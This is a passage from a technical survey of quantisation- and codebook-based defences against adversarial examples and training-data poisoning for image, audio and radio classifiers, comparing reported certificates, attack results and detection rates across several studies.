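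A missing certificate is therefore not evidence of a successful attack. At ε = 0.3, only 0.02% of the digits had a candidate that the classifier was found to misclassify. The paper plots the certificates beside attack results for an adversarially trained network with the same kind of codebook. That network still classified 97.24% of digits correctly under attack at the same budget. If the certificates are for that network, as the matching clean accuracy suggests, its true robustness is between 4.31% and 97.24%.

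### What attacks left standing

The attack experiments cover data for which certificates cannot be obtained. Chen and colleagues ran quantiser-aware attacks, applying PGD to the whole pipeline with a smooth approximation of the rounding step. They tested networks with ordinary training ("standard" below) and adversarial training, and retrained most of them on rounded images.

Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, GTSRB has pictures of German traffic signs, and ImageNet has photographs in many categories. Perturbation budgets for the two greyscale datasets are on a scale from 0 to 1, and budgets for the others are in colour steps out of 255.

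| Data and base network | Budget | Codewords | Clean | Attacked | Clean, retrained | Attacked, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 0.3 | no rounding | 99.17% | 0.00% | – | – |
| | | 2 | 98.81% | 75.35% | 99.15% | 80.91% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.3 | no rounding | 98.40% | 92.72% | – | – |
| | | 2 | 98.17% | 97.24% | 98.56% | 92.80% |
| Fashion-MNIST, standard | 0.1 | no rounding | 91.18% | 0.00% | – | – |
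| | | 2 | 77.18% | 38.07% | 86.74% | 41.75% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 2 | no rounding | 95.01% | 4.20% | – | – |
| | | 2 | 24.20% | 15.90% | 68.50% | 46.70% |
| | | 50 | 67.70% | 12.50% | 89.70% | 37.10% |
| | | 300 | 91.30% | 7.60% | 94.40% | 20.50% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 8 | no rounding | 87.25% | 45.50% | – | – |
| | | 300 | 87.30% | 46.90% | 86.80% | 46.60% |
| GTSRB, standard | 8 | no rounding | 97.35% | 7.83% | – | – |
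| | | 300 | 96.80% | 16.22% | 96.84% | 17.08% |
| ImageNet, standard | 1 | no rounding | 94.50% | 27.50% | – | – |
| | | 300 | 89.30% | 34.80% | – | – |

On MNIST, two codewords raise a standard network's accuracy under attack from 0% to about 75%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a codebook large enough to keep clean accuracy above 90% adds only 3.4 percentage points to accuracy under attack, and only 1.4 for the adversarially trained network. The ImageNet result looks better than it is because the attack took a single step, with a perturbation budget of one colour level.

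Retraining helps the standard CIFAR-10 networks. Against an attack budget of 2, retraining with 50 codewords raises accuracy from 12.5% to 37.1%, and clean accuracy recovers to 89.7%. But the adversarially trained network keeps 45.5% accuracy against a larger budget of 8 without any codebook. On MNIST, retraining lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack from 97.24% to 92.80%.

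To test whether fitting the codebook to the data helps, 500 fitted codewords can be compared fairly with an even grid of eight levels per channel, which gives 512 colours. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, the fitted codebook had higher clean accuracy, 91.21% against 83.66%, but accuracy under attack was about the same, at 9.01% for the fitted codebook and 9.12% for the grid. After retraining, the grid was ahead under attack, 28.13% to 19.81%. Separation may explain this, since neighbouring levels in the grid are about 36 colour steps apart, while the fitting algorithm at this size only guarantees that codewords are more than 16 apart. Chen and colleagues also tried k-medoids, a standard clustering method, and got similar results except on Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy under attack rose from 38.07% to 48.44%.

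### Why a larger codebook is easier to attack

The trade-off appears even with a single pixel whose range, from 0 to 1, is divided into m stripes with alternating correct labels. If there are far fewer codewords than stripes, every codeword covers stripes of both classes, so no classifier working from the codewords can be accurate. Accuracy becomes possible with about m codewords, but neighbouring codewords are then only about a stripe apart, and a small shift changes the label.

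The labels people give photographs don't alternate in narrow stripes. Chen and colleagues argue that a standard network's decisions do change over tiny distances, and that a codebook fine enough to preserve the network's clean accuracy is also fine enough for an attacker to exploit. This argument is consistent with the gains from retraining, which changes the network's decisions but not the codebook.

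Colour space also limits how far apart codewords can be. It has three coordinates, each running from 0 to 255. Two codewords can be 255 steps apart, but among 300 codewords some pair must be within 42.5 steps of each other. Fitting codewords to real colours brings them closer together. CIFAR-10's training images contain about 4 million distinct colours, and plots show no clearly separate clusters. The densest region runs along the greys, where one colour has more than 1.5 million pixels within 8 steps of it. The fitting algorithm puts its codewords along the greys, so they represent vivid colours poorly and still aren't well separated.

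MNIST is different because nearly all its pixels are close to black or white. To compare the two datasets, Chen and colleagues count the distinct rounded images that an attacker can produce from one original. This is the product, over all pixels, of the number of codewords each can reach. In the median MNIST image, about 47 of the 784 pixels can flip, which gives 2^47 outcomes, or roughly 140 trillion. (The paper's text gives the number of outcomes as 47, but that is the exponent.) For the median CIFAR-10 image with 300 codewords, the count is about 300^276, a 684-digit number, which means each pixel can reach between four and five codewords on average.

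These counts measure how many outcomes an attacker can choose from, not whether any of them fools the classifier. Chen and colleagues assume that a standard network misclassifies some images close to almost every image, so an attacker with many outcomes can probably reach one. They support this assumption with argument and experiment but do not prove it. It holds less well for an adversarially trained network, which is how one could keep 46.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the same 300-codeword codebook. The 140 trillion outcomes on MNIST would be ample for an attacker if the classifier were fragile enough.

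The count may also explain why adversarial retraining failed to generalise. With 50 codewords on CIFAR-10, retraining reached nearly 100% accuracy on attacked training images but never more than 50% on attacked test images. Retraining can correct the labels of the outcomes reachable from training images, but test images lead to different outcomes.

### Codebooks built from the image itself

Chen and colleagues say that their arguments extend from single pixels to patches. The derivation of the certificate certainly does, because it requires only that distances obey the triangle inequality. Patches have more coordinates, so codewords can be farther apart, but perturbations can also be larger. A 4 by 4 colour patch has 48 values, so changing each by 8 steps moves the patch a Euclidean distance of about 55.

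One family of defences relies on randomness instead of separation, so an attack has to change the probabilities of the rounded images, not just push a pixel over a boundary. *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization* (Zhang and Liang, 2019) introduced the first of these, RandDisc. It samples pixels from the input image, adds Gaussian noise to them and picks a few as the codebook. It then adds fresh noise to every pixel and rounds each one to the nearest codeword. A pixel close to one codeword is nearly always rounded to it, with or without an attack. If a pixel is halfway between two codewords, it is rounded to either at random, and a small perturbation changes the probabilities only slightly.

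The guarantee uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is zero when they are identical. Write D for the KL divergence between the rounded versions of the clean and attacked images. Classifying the rounded images cannot increase it, because processing data never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. Let M be the classifier's lead on the clean image, meaning the probability of the correct label minus that of the likeliest wrong one. Pinsker's inequality, which converts KL divergence into a limit on differences in probability, then gives

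lead on the attacked image ≥ M − √(2D)

The correct label remains the most probable if D < M²/2. Since M is at most 1, this requires D to be below 0.5. The defender runs the classifier t times on freshly randomised copies and takes the most frequent label. With K classes and δ = M²/2 − D, the chance that this label is wrong is at most K·exp(−2tδ²). For ten classes and δ = 0.1, about 345 runs bring it below 1%.

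The hard part is showing that D is small for every possible perturbation. For an image with n pixels and q channels, noise of standard deviation σ by itself gives

D ≤ nqε² / (2σ²)

On MNIST with ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.15, this bound is 174, hundreds of times too large. For RandDisc, Zhang and Liang prove a bound with two parts:

D ≤ sqε² / (2τ²) + the sum over pixels of each pixel's worst-case divergence, given the codebook

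The first part limits the attacker's influence on the codebook. Here s is the number of sampled pixels and τ is the noise added to them. The second part limits the attacker's influence on the rounding and is small for pixels close to a codeword.

Zhang and Liang report that on MNIST, if they shrink the image first, certified accuracy is always higher than the undefended network's accuracy under attack, which is 12.0% at ε = 0.1. It is unclear how they obtained the certificates at that budget. With their listed experimental settings (s = 100 and τ = 0.15), the first part of the bound alone is about 22, so they must have used other settings or a tighter estimate. They also cite a certified training method that uses no codebook and reaches 97.7% on MNIST.

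On ImageNet the certificates are useful only for budgets below 0.1, a tenth of the smallest change an 8-bit image can record, because the bound adds up over pixels and these images have far more pixels.

RandDisc was much more accurate under actual attacks than its certificates guarantee. Zhang and Liang attacked a smooth approximation of it, averaging the gradient over 100 random draws at each step. At budgets of 1, 2 and 4 colour steps, it kept 56.0%, 46.0% and 29.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 16.0%, 6.0% and 2.3% for the undefended network. Without the noise, accuracy under attack was very low. Noise and rounding also reduce accuracy on clean images. In a separate test, with an adversarially trained base network and half as much noise, RandDisc lowered it from 97.1% to 88.6%. A fixed codebook removes the attacker's influence over the codewords, but replacing the image's own colours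 with eight fixed ones in the smooth version reduced accuracy at a budget of 4 from 30.5% to 15.9%.

*Adversarial Defenses via Vector Quantization* (Dong and Mao, 2023) extends RandDisc from pixels to patches. Its first method, pRD, cuts the image into non-overlapping square patches, adds noise and groups the noisy patches into k clusters, whose centres form the codebook. It then adds fresh noise to each original patch and replaces the result with the nearest centre. The second method, swRD, slides a window across the image one pixel at a time, so most pixels belong to many patches. Each pixel's new value is a weighted average over the quantised patches that cover it, with more weight on patches that quantisation changed less.

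| Data and method | Clean | Attacked, smaller budget | Attacked, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (budgets 0.16 and 0.32) | | | |
| RandDisc | 98.57% | 96.08% | 62.09% |
| pRD | 96.26% | 92.26% | 89.94% |
| swRD | 98.80% | 96.76% | 95.59% |
| MART, a form of adversarial training | 98.24% | 90.61% | 82.58% |
| CIFAR-10 (budgets 8 and 16) | | | |
| RandDisc, 10 centres | 82.64% | 19.77% | 3.54% |
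| pRD, 10 centres | 62.84% | 52.82% | 45.29% |
| pRD, 20 centres | 73.65% | 53.51% | 37.78% |
| swRD, 4 by 4 windows, 25 centres | 77.57% | 68.04% | 62.04% |
| MART | 83.07% | 57.57% | 32.19% |

Patches seem to help a great deal. In the two pRD rows for CIFAR-10, though, doubling the number of centres raises clean accuracy by 11 points and lowers accuracy under attack at the larger budget by 7.5 points. Larger patches eased this trade-off. Training the classifier on rounded images also helped, and raised swRD's accuracy to 81.45% at a budget of 16 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

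These figures are weaker evidence than those for RandDisc on ImageNet. Dong and Mao call their attack white-box PGD, but they give no substitute gradient for the clustering or the rounding, so it is not clear that the attacker took the defence into account.

Dong and Mao restate Zhang and Liang's theorem and conclude that their methods have higher certified accuracy than RandDisc, but they report no certified accuracies. They compare only estimates of the KL divergence. For each image and one attacked version of it, they drew 10,000 codebooks, fitted a mixture of bell curves to them and estimated the divergence by sampling. The estimates were lower for pRD and swRD at larger budgets but lower for RandDisc at small ones, and they were "highly sensitive" to the number of curves in the mixture. A certificate requires an upper bound on the divergence for every perturbation in the box, but these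 estimates cover only the one that PGD found.

The simple noise bound is far too large to certify pRD at a budget of 8. The output of pRD depends on two noisy copies of the image, each with a noise level of 4 colour steps. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the bound is D ≤ 192ε², which is below 0.5 only when ε is under about 0.05. At ε = 8, it is 12,288. The true divergence may be far smaller, but nobody has proved that it is small enough for a certificate.

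### Learned latent codebooks

An encoder could in principle create the separation that colours lack. The purifier by Branch and colleagues has 512 codewords of 256 numbers each. A designer could place one codeword at +1 and another at −1 on each of the 256 axes, and every pair would be at least √2 apart. Colours have only three dimensions, where 512 codewords of length 1 cannot all be that far apart.

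The certificate also carries over, with one change. If an attack can move the vector at a position by at most ρ, that position can only reach codewords whose distance from the original vector is at most 2ρ more than the nearest codeword's. The defender then runs the decoder and classifier on every combination of reachable codewords. This requires a proven value for ρ and a codebook that leaves most positions with only one reachable codeword.

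*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) gives a theorem linking robustness in latent space to robustness in input space. Suppose a classifier's answer cannot change within a distance ε of an input's latent vector, and the encoder stretches distances from that input by at most a factor L. Then the answer cannot change within ε/L of the input. Without a limit on L, a guarantee in latent space does not imply one for the input.

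This also limits how much separation an encoder can create. If two clean inputs have different codewords at some position, their latent vectors there are at least s − 2q apart, where s is the separation between codewords and q bounds the quantisation error. The inputs must therefore be at least (s − 2q)/L apart. Rounding is guaranteed to erase input shifts smaller than (s/2 − q)/L, which is at most half the distance between the two inputs. Stretching latent space does not help, because L grows along with s. The encoder can do better only by giving similar inputs the same codewords, which means discarding the difference between them. That may be acceptable for telling a dog from a ship, but a purifier that has to reproduce fine detail cannot discard much.

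Khan and colleagues describe the same tension in training, where reducing L also shrinks the distances between latent vectors, and with them the margins. Their classifier labels an encoded image by its nearest learned prototype. To keep L low, they add Gaussian noise to each training image and penalise the encoder when it stretches the distance between the original and noisy images too much. On MNIST, this classifier kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.20, while the accuracy of models without the penalty essentially collapsed. But sampling random neighbours doesn't prove an upper bound on L, and Khan and colleagues call the robustness "empirical rather than certified". Computing L exactly is intractable in general, even for two-layer networks.

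Voráček and Hein avoid the encoder problem by measuring the attack in feature space. One of their prototype classifiers uses LPIPS, a distance between images computed from the internal features of a fixed network, and defines the attacker's budget by the same distance. Khan and colleagues report that it has 80.3% clean accuracy and 40.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. This certificate does not give one for a pixel budget such as 8/255. It is also easier to obtain than a certificate for a VQ-VAE, because the nearest prototype gives the label, with no decoder and no combinations of positions to check.

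As of late 2026, no certificate appears to have been published for a defence that rounds to a learned latent codebook. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic report experiments on their radio defence but no bound. Recent work supplies some of the parts for a certificate. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) is a tutorial on networks designed to have a known limit on L, and such a network could serve as the encoder. It notes that the method is not confined to images or to the usual norms. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) certifies autoencoders with continuous, random latent vectors by bounding the decoder's worst error over a chosen region of latent space. With a codebook, that region would become a finite list of codeword combinations.

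## Measurements of where perturbed inputs land

Without a certificate, the case for a learned codebook depends on measurement. The obvious test of the closeness assumption is to compare the distributions of quantisation error for clean and attacked inputs. No published study of a VQ-VAE defence appears to have done this. Researchers have counted the codewords that an attack changes far more often than they have measured how far attacked vectors lie from the codebook. The nearest thing to a direct test comes from image retrieval, where most attacked images landed closer to their codewords than clean images did.

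### Quantisation error in image retrieval

Systems that search for similar pictures often use deep hashing, in which a network gives every image a short binary code. The network outputs K numbers between −1 and 1, and the sign of each becomes one bit of the code. The system returns the stored images whose codes differ from the query's in the fewest bits. Taking the signs rounds the output to the nearest corner of a K-dimensional cube, so this step is a nearest-codeword quantiser with a fixed codebook of 2^K codewords.

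Xiao, Wang and Gao (2023), in *Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Adversarial Detection in Deep Image Retrieval*, compared quantisation errors for clean and attacked images in such a system. They measured the error as the sum of the gaps between the K outputs and their bits. They used two kinds of PGD-based attack. The targeted attack pushes an image's outputs towards the code of a category the attacker has chosen, and the untargeted attack pushes them as far as possible from the image's own code. On ImageNet, the errors for the targeted attacks and about 60% of the untargeted attacks clustered around zero, clearly below those for clean images.

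This follows from how the attacks work. An attacker cannot use the gradient of the sign function, so the targeted attack minimises the distance between the continuous outputs and the target code. This distance shrinks with every step and equals the quantisation error once the signs match. Training also penalises quantisation error on clean images, but it must do so across the whole dataset while keeping the codes of dissimilar images apart. Xiao and colleagues also gave that penalty a weight of only 0.0001. Untargeted attacks reach zero error less often because they can ruin the search results before flipping every bit.

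With these codes, a small error guarantees a large margin. An output of 0.9 is 0.1 from its bit value of 1 and 0.9 from the boundary at zero, so if an image's errors add up to 0.2, every output is at least 0.8 from its boundary. An attacked image can therefore be farther from the boundaries of the wrong cell than a clean image is from those of the right one. In this measured case, a successful attack ended close to a wrong codeword.

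Xiao and colleagues built a detector that flags images whose quantisation error is suspiciously small. They combined it with a check that compares an image's code before and after blurring. At a budget of 32 colour steps, adding the error detector to the blurring check raised the detection rate for targeted attacks from 74.6% to 98.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.4% to 98.3% on ImageNet.

Another test used an attacker who knew about both checks and about a third, which measures how far an image's code is from its search results. This attacker sought a large quantisation error while trying to satisfy the other two checks. The most evasive setting cut the detection rate to about 40%, although only about 45% of attempts then produced a working attack. When the error check became less reliable, the other two became more reliable, which suggests that quantisation error alone would be a poor detector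 against such an attacker.

These results may not carry over to a VQ-VAE. The hashing attacks' objective includes a term that pulls outputs towards codewords. Ordinary attacks on a classifier have no such term and may leave the vectors further from the codebook. The training penalty was also weak, so clean images may have been unusually far from their codes. Still, the results show that nearest-codeword rounding does not always place clean inputs closer to codewords than perturbed ones, because here the perturbed inputs were closer.

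### Which codewords change in radio signals

Garuso and colleagues studied a learned codebook, but measured which codewords were chosen rather than the distance to them. Their VQ-VAE encodes a radio signal of 1,024 samples as 64 codewords, each chosen from a codebook of 128. They attacked a separate classifier with FGSM and PGD, using budgets from 0.01 to 0.3, and then passed the attacked signals through the VQ-VAE. One version of FGSM changed each sample's amplitude but not its phase. None of the attacks took the quantiser into account.

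Because their quantiser samples its codewords, some positions change even without an attack. To allow for this, they divided each measurement by the change between two encodings of the same clean signal:

Hamming distance = (positions that differ between the clean and attacked encodings) / (positions that differ between two clean encodings)

Set distance = (codewords that appear only under attack) / (codewords that appear in only one of two clean encodings)

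Each count is an average over many signals. A value of 1 means the attack changes the encoding no more than the quantiser's own randomness does. If two clean encodings typically differ at 8 positions and the attacked encoding differs at 12, the Hamming distance is 12/8 = 1.5.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose a clean input is encoded as codewords 5, 5, 9, 9. If an attack changes the encoding to 9, 9, 5, 5, every position changes but no new codeword appears. If the attack produces 5, 5, 9, 70 instead, only one position changes, but it changes to a new codeword.

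The results for 2FSK, a simple signal that sends bits by switching between two frequencies, resembled the second case. Under the phase-preserving attack at ε = 0.3, it had the lowest Hamming distance of the six signal types and the highest set distance. Few positions changed, but those that did often changed to codewords that clean 2FSK signals do not use. The classifier still recognised 2FSK well. Garuso and colleagues think this is because its constant amplitude sets it apart from most of the other types even under a strong perturbation.

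They conjecture that the unusual codewords appear because all six signal types share one codebook. A simple signal needs only a few of the 128 codewords, which leaves many others that an attack can push it towards. They also note that their 2FSK signals have eight samples per symbol, compared with two for the other types, which gives an attacker more values to alter per symbol.

Part of the pattern may come from the normalisation. If clean 2FSK signals use only a few codewords, two clean encodings will contain almost the same set, and dividing by the small difference between those sets inflates the set distance. If the quantiser often swaps those few codewords between positions, clean encodings will differ at many positions, and dividing by that large difference makes the Hamming distance look small. The histograms of codeword use are better evidence, because they show attacked 2FSK signals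 using codewords that clean ones did not use.

It is tempting to read those new codewords as a sign that the attacked vectors have moved away from the codebook, but neither distance can show this. The quantiser chooses codeword k with a probability proportional to exp(−||z − e_k||²), so the odds between two codewords depend only on the difference between their squared distances from z:

odds of e_i over e_j = exp(||z − e_j||² − ||z − e_i||²)

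A shift at right angles to every line joining two codewords adds the same amount to the squared distance to each codeword, so it increases the quantisation error but leaves the odds unchanged. The codewords here have 512 numbers each, and the lines joining 128 codewords span at most 127 dimensions. That leaves at least 385 dimensions in which a vector can drift away from the codebook without changing the odds. A shift in a random direction would have about three-quarters of its squared length in those dimensions.

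The VQ-VAE restored the signals fairly well at ε = 0.2 but often failed at 0.3. Under the phase-preserving attack at 0.3, the classifier still mislabelled the three signal types that carry data in their phase, even though the attack had altered only amplitudes. Under PGD at 0.3, only 2FSK survived. The training signals have a standard deviation of 0.25, so a perturbation of 0.3 is stronger than the signal itself. Garuso and colleagues call such an attack unreasonable and easy to detect, but included it to see how the codebook behaves at the limit. They suspect that the VQ-VAE begins to collapse onto too few codewords above 0.2.

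### Changed codewords and changed predictions

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) tested whether the number of changed tokens predicts an attack's success. They used TiTok, which encodes an image as 128 tokens, each an index into a codebook of 8,192 codewords. Their attack does not use the classifier and moves the encoder's outputs as far as it can from their values for the clean image. They ran it on 500 ImageNet images and counted the changed tokens separately for attacks that did and did not fool FuseLIP, a model that matches images with text.

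| Model | Budget | Tokens changed when the attack succeeded | Tokens changed when it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuseLIP-S | 2/255 | 124.5 | 76.8 |
| FuseLIP-S | 4/255 | 127.4 | 125.4 |
| FuseLIP-B | 2/255 | 122.8 | 118.3 |
| FuseLIP-B | 4/255 | 127.0 | 126.0 |

At the larger perturbation budget, failed attacks changed about 98% of the tokens, almost as many as successful attacks did. The replacement codewords must often have been similar enough in meaning for FuseLIP's answer to stay the same. Counting changed tokens does not distinguish swaps between near-identical codewords from swaps between unrelated ones.

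Bhagwatkar and colleagues then fine-tuned the encoders to produce stable outputs under this attack. The average number of changed tokens fell to zero in every setting except one. For FuseLIP-B with the mildest fine-tuning and a budget of 4/255, successful attacks changed 105 tokens on average and failed ones changed 18.

The zeros apply only to the attack that the encoders had been trained to resist. With one of the fine-tuned encoders that scored zero, an attack on the whole FuseLIP-B pipeline at the same 4/255 budget reduced accuracy on ten ImageNet classes from 89.6% to 48.8%. That attack must have changed some of the tokens, because FuseLIP receives nothing else from the image.

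In audio, by contrast, the abstract of *Trade-offs Between Capacity and Robustness in Neural Audio Codecs*, an earlier version of the study by Prescott and colleagues, reports that changes in codebook tokens "strongly correlate with transcription error". The abstract of the later version omits this finding. A correlation could also arise because larger perturbations both change more tokens and cause more errors, even if the number of changed tokens has no effect of its own. For radio classifiers, Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic found smaller set distances with their built-in quantiser than with their purifier, yet the purifier was slightly more robust.

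### LQ-VAE and small latent shifts

Kyatham and colleagues come closest to showing that an attack can leave the code almost intact. In their purifier, LQ-VAE, at most three of the 64 bits flipped in more than 90% of attacked MNIST digits. The attack was Carlini–Wagner, which searches for the perturbation of smallest Euclidean length that changes the label. In a two-dimensional plot of the encoder's outputs, the attacked digits also overlap the clean ones.

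This can happen even when those outputs are not near codewords. With LQ-VAE's thresholds at ±0.674, an output of 2 becomes −1 even though it is closer to +1, so the distance between an output and its bit has no useful meaning. Training also pushes clean outputs towards a bell curve, under which about 13% of them lie within 0.1 of a threshold. Any stability LQ-VAE has must therefore come from keeping the latent shift small.

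A perturbation may shift the encoder's output by more than the 0.03 that Kyatham and colleagues assumed. They multiplied a Lipschitz constant of 0.1 by a perturbation of 0.3, but 0.3 is their FGSM budget for each pixel, whereas the penalty that controls the encoder's stretching uses Euclidean length. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3 gives a perturbation of length 8.4, so the same constant would allow a latent shift of up to 0.84. The reported accuracies are consistent with a larger shift under FGSM. With the first of their three MNIST classifiers, LQ-VAE had 97.66% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which keeps the Euclidean length small, and 89.17% under FGSM.

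The main results are averages over three classifiers and several attack methods, all of which attacked the classifier alone. The classifiers sorted CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, by gender.

| Data | Clean, undefended | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, with LQ-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.06% | 13.65% | 93.76% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.00% | 8.07% | 77.40% |
| CelebA | 95.99% | 7.37% | 74.01% |

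Kyatham and colleagues also ran a quantiser-aware attack, replacing the rounding step with a smooth curve to obtain a surrogate gradient. Accuracy under this attack was 83.70% on MNIST and 57.41% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with averages of 86.3% and 71.2% under FGSM attacks on the classifier alone. Knowing about the quantiser therefore helped the attacker a little on MNIST and considerably more on Fashion-MNIST.

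This was a weak test because the attack was single-step FGSM. Depending on a constant the experimenter chooses, the smooth curve can also be nearly as steep as the original rounding, which leaves its gradient close to zero except near the thresholds. Kyatham and colleagues write that the rounding makes a gradient-based attack on the defence "impossible", but later say that LQ-VAE does not rely on obscuring gradients. They argue that even their quantiser-aware examples receive the same codes as clean digits. But the bit counts they cite come from the Carlini–Wagner examples, and the accuracy could not have fallen if the codes were identical.

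A conference poster by Kyatham and colleagues repeats the bit-flip result and the 83% accuracy without a new evaluation. Other researchers appear not to have published a later test, so it is unknown how many bits a multi-step attack on the full pipeline would flip.

### Detecting attacks by resynthesis

Resynthesis avoids looking at the codewords at all. Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification*, applied it to systems that check whether a recording comes from a particular person. Such a system compares the recording with a stored sample of the person's voice and gives a similarity score, s. The detector passes the recording through a neural audio codec, scores the reconstruction to get s′, and flags the recording as an attack if

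|s − s′| > τ

The operator decides what share of genuine recordings the detector may flag by mistake, and sets the threshold τ accordingly. This requires no examples of attacks.

Chen, Du and colleagues attacked the verifier with a repeated version of FGSM and tested 15 codec models from six families. With DAC, the best codec, the score changes for genuine recordings were mostly close to zero, while those for attacked recordings peaked around 0.3. The table gives detection rates at an attack budget of 10 for one model from each family and for Parallel WaveGAN, an earlier method that resynthesises speech without a codebook.

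| Resynthesis model | Codebooks | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAC, 16 kHz | 12 | 99.02% | 97.90% |
| FunCodec | 32 | 98.08% | 96.32% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 8 | 92.75% | 86.74% |
| AcademiCodec, 24 kHz | 4 | 83.32% | 72.45% |
| AudioDec | 8 | 82.41% | 71.12% |
| EnCodec | 2 | 48.52% | 31.83% |
| Parallel WaveGAN | none | 97.30% | 94.76% |

Halving the attack budget lowered DAC's detection rate to 90.97% at a 1% false-alarm rate. EnCodec did worst because the score changes it caused in genuine and attacked recordings overlapped. It used only two codebooks, so it probably distorted genuine speech enough to change the scores even without an attack.

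This is good evidence that attacked recordings have fragile scores, but weak evidence about where the recordings land relative to a codebook. Parallel WaveGAN, which has no codewords, detected nearly as many attacks, and the coarsest quantiser detected the fewest. A codec can also detect attacks without removing their effect. Chen, Du and colleagues measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the verifier wrongly accepts impostors as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. After reconstruction by FunCodec, it was 3.45% on clean recordings but 50.97% on attacked ones, no better than guessing. FunCodec still detected 98.08% of the attacks at a 5% false alarm rate, because it changed the scores without correcting them.

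None of the attackers in these experiments knew about the detector. An attacker who did could look for a perturbation that fools the verifier both before and after resynthesis. This would make s and s′ similar, so the detector would fail too. Prescott and colleagues found that codec-aware attacks on speech recognition can produce perturbations that stay harmful after reconstruction. The high detection rates therefore hold only for attackers who ignore the codec.

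## Quantised reconstruction before an unchanged classifier

The codec detector only accepts or rejects a recording, whereas a purifier passes its reconstruction to the classifier, so the reconstruction must remove the perturbation and still be good enough to classify. PureVQ-GAN, the purifier by Branch and colleagues, has some of the best reported results for images, but they are for poisoned training data, not test-time attacks, which target an already trained classifier.

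### Poisoning the training data

A poisoner alters training images slightly so that the classifier learns a hidden flaw. Branch and colleagues tested three poisoning attacks, each of which altered 1% of the training images and left their labels correct. Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PureGen*, the work on which PureVQ-GAN builds, describe how these attacks operate:

- Gradient Matching alters images so that training on them changes the weights in much the same way as training on a chosen target image with the wrong label.
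- Bullseye Polytope surrounds the target image with poisoned images in the network's feature space, so that the target picks up their label.
- Narcissus hides a faint pattern in training images of one class. Adding the pattern to another image at test time then makes the classifier assign it to that class.

The first two attacks succeed if the trained classifier mislabels the unaltered target as the class the attacker intended. Branch and colleagues purify both training and test images, so the Narcissus pattern has to survive purification twice.

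A poison also has to work through a whole training run that the attacker cannot control. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded about 45% of the time, whereas PGD often reduces an undefended classifier's accuracy to almost zero. A purifier may therefore stop a poison by removing only part of it.

### PureVQ-GAN's design and results

PureVQ-GAN is a VQ-VAE with an 8 by 8 grid of positions and 512 codewords. During training, a discriminator network learns to tell its reconstructions from real images. The VQ-VAE's loss includes a term, weighted by 0.1, that discourages blurry output by penalising reconstructions the discriminator can tell from real images.

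Branch and colleagues trained the purifier on the poisoned dataset itself, then trained an ordinary ResNet-18 classifier on the purified images. They kept the classifier's design and training method the same, but its weights differed because it was not trained on the original images.

The table compares PureVQ-GAN with other defences. Friendly noise adds noise fitted to each image. The two PureGen purifiers have no codebook. One repeatedly changes an image slightly to raise a model's score for how natural it is, and the other adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model. Each cell gives the poison's success rate, then accuracy on clean test images.

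| Defence | Gradient Matching | Narcissus | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.00% / 94.84% | 43.95% / 94.89% | 46.00% / 89.84% |
| Friendly noise | 0.00% / 91.15% | 8.32% / 91.01% | 8.00% / 87.82% |
| JPEG | 0.00% / 90.00% | 1.78% / 92.94% | 0.00% / 90.40% |
| PureGen, energy-based | 1.00% / 92.98% | 1.39% / 92.92% | 0.00% / 87.52% |
| PureGen, diffusion | 0.00% / 90.93% | 1.64% / 90.99% | 0.00% / 91.53% |
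| PureVQ-GAN | 0.00% / 92.80% | 1.64% / 94.61% | 0.00% / 91.43% |

PureVQ-GAN and JPEG compression both nearly eliminate all three attacks. They differ on Narcissus by 0.14 percentage points, while each method's results vary by about a point between classes. The zero success rates are also imprecise. Bhat and colleagues ran 100 Gradient Matching trials and 50 Bullseye Polytope trials. If Branch and colleagues did the same, zero successes in 50 Bullseye Polytope trials would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

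PureVQ-GAN's advantage over JPEG is its clean accuracy, which is 1.0 to 2.8 points higher. Its main advantage over the PureGen purifiers is speed. It runs more than 50 times faster because it needs one pass per image instead of hundreds of steps.

### What stops the poison

JPEG can stop these attacks without a learned codebook, by rounding the strengths of fixed frequency patterns to evenly spaced levels. The PureGen purifiers can stop the attacks without any rounding, and friendly noise can do the same for Gradient Matching.

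Branch and colleagues also varied the codebook's size. With only 64 codewords, the poison success rate was effectively zero. Increasing the number to 512 improved clean accuracy, but 2,048 added little, and the model used only 500 to 600 of the codewords. They conclude that "quantization is the primary factor disabling poisons". But every version they tested had a quantiser, so the experiment cannot separate the quantiser's effect from that of the encoder and decoder.

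Codebook size had no effect, which also suggests that the test was easy. In Dong and Mao's test-time experiments, by contrast, increasing RandDisc's codebook from 10 to 25 colours reduced accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 19.77% to 2.16% at a budget of 8.

Removing the discriminator left the defence strong but made the reconstructions blurrier and lowered clean accuracy. This complicates Branch and colleagues' explanation of why the purifier can learn from poisoned data. They argue that the discriminator learns what natural images look like from the 99% of images that are clean, and so steers the purifier away from reproducing the poison. If the purifier defends nearly as well without a discriminator, something else must be mainly responsible for keeping it from reproducing the poison.

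The purifier left out the poison even though it was trained on poisoned data and the reconstruction loss penalised it for doing so. A defender may therefore not need a clean dataset, at least when only 1% of the images are poisoned.

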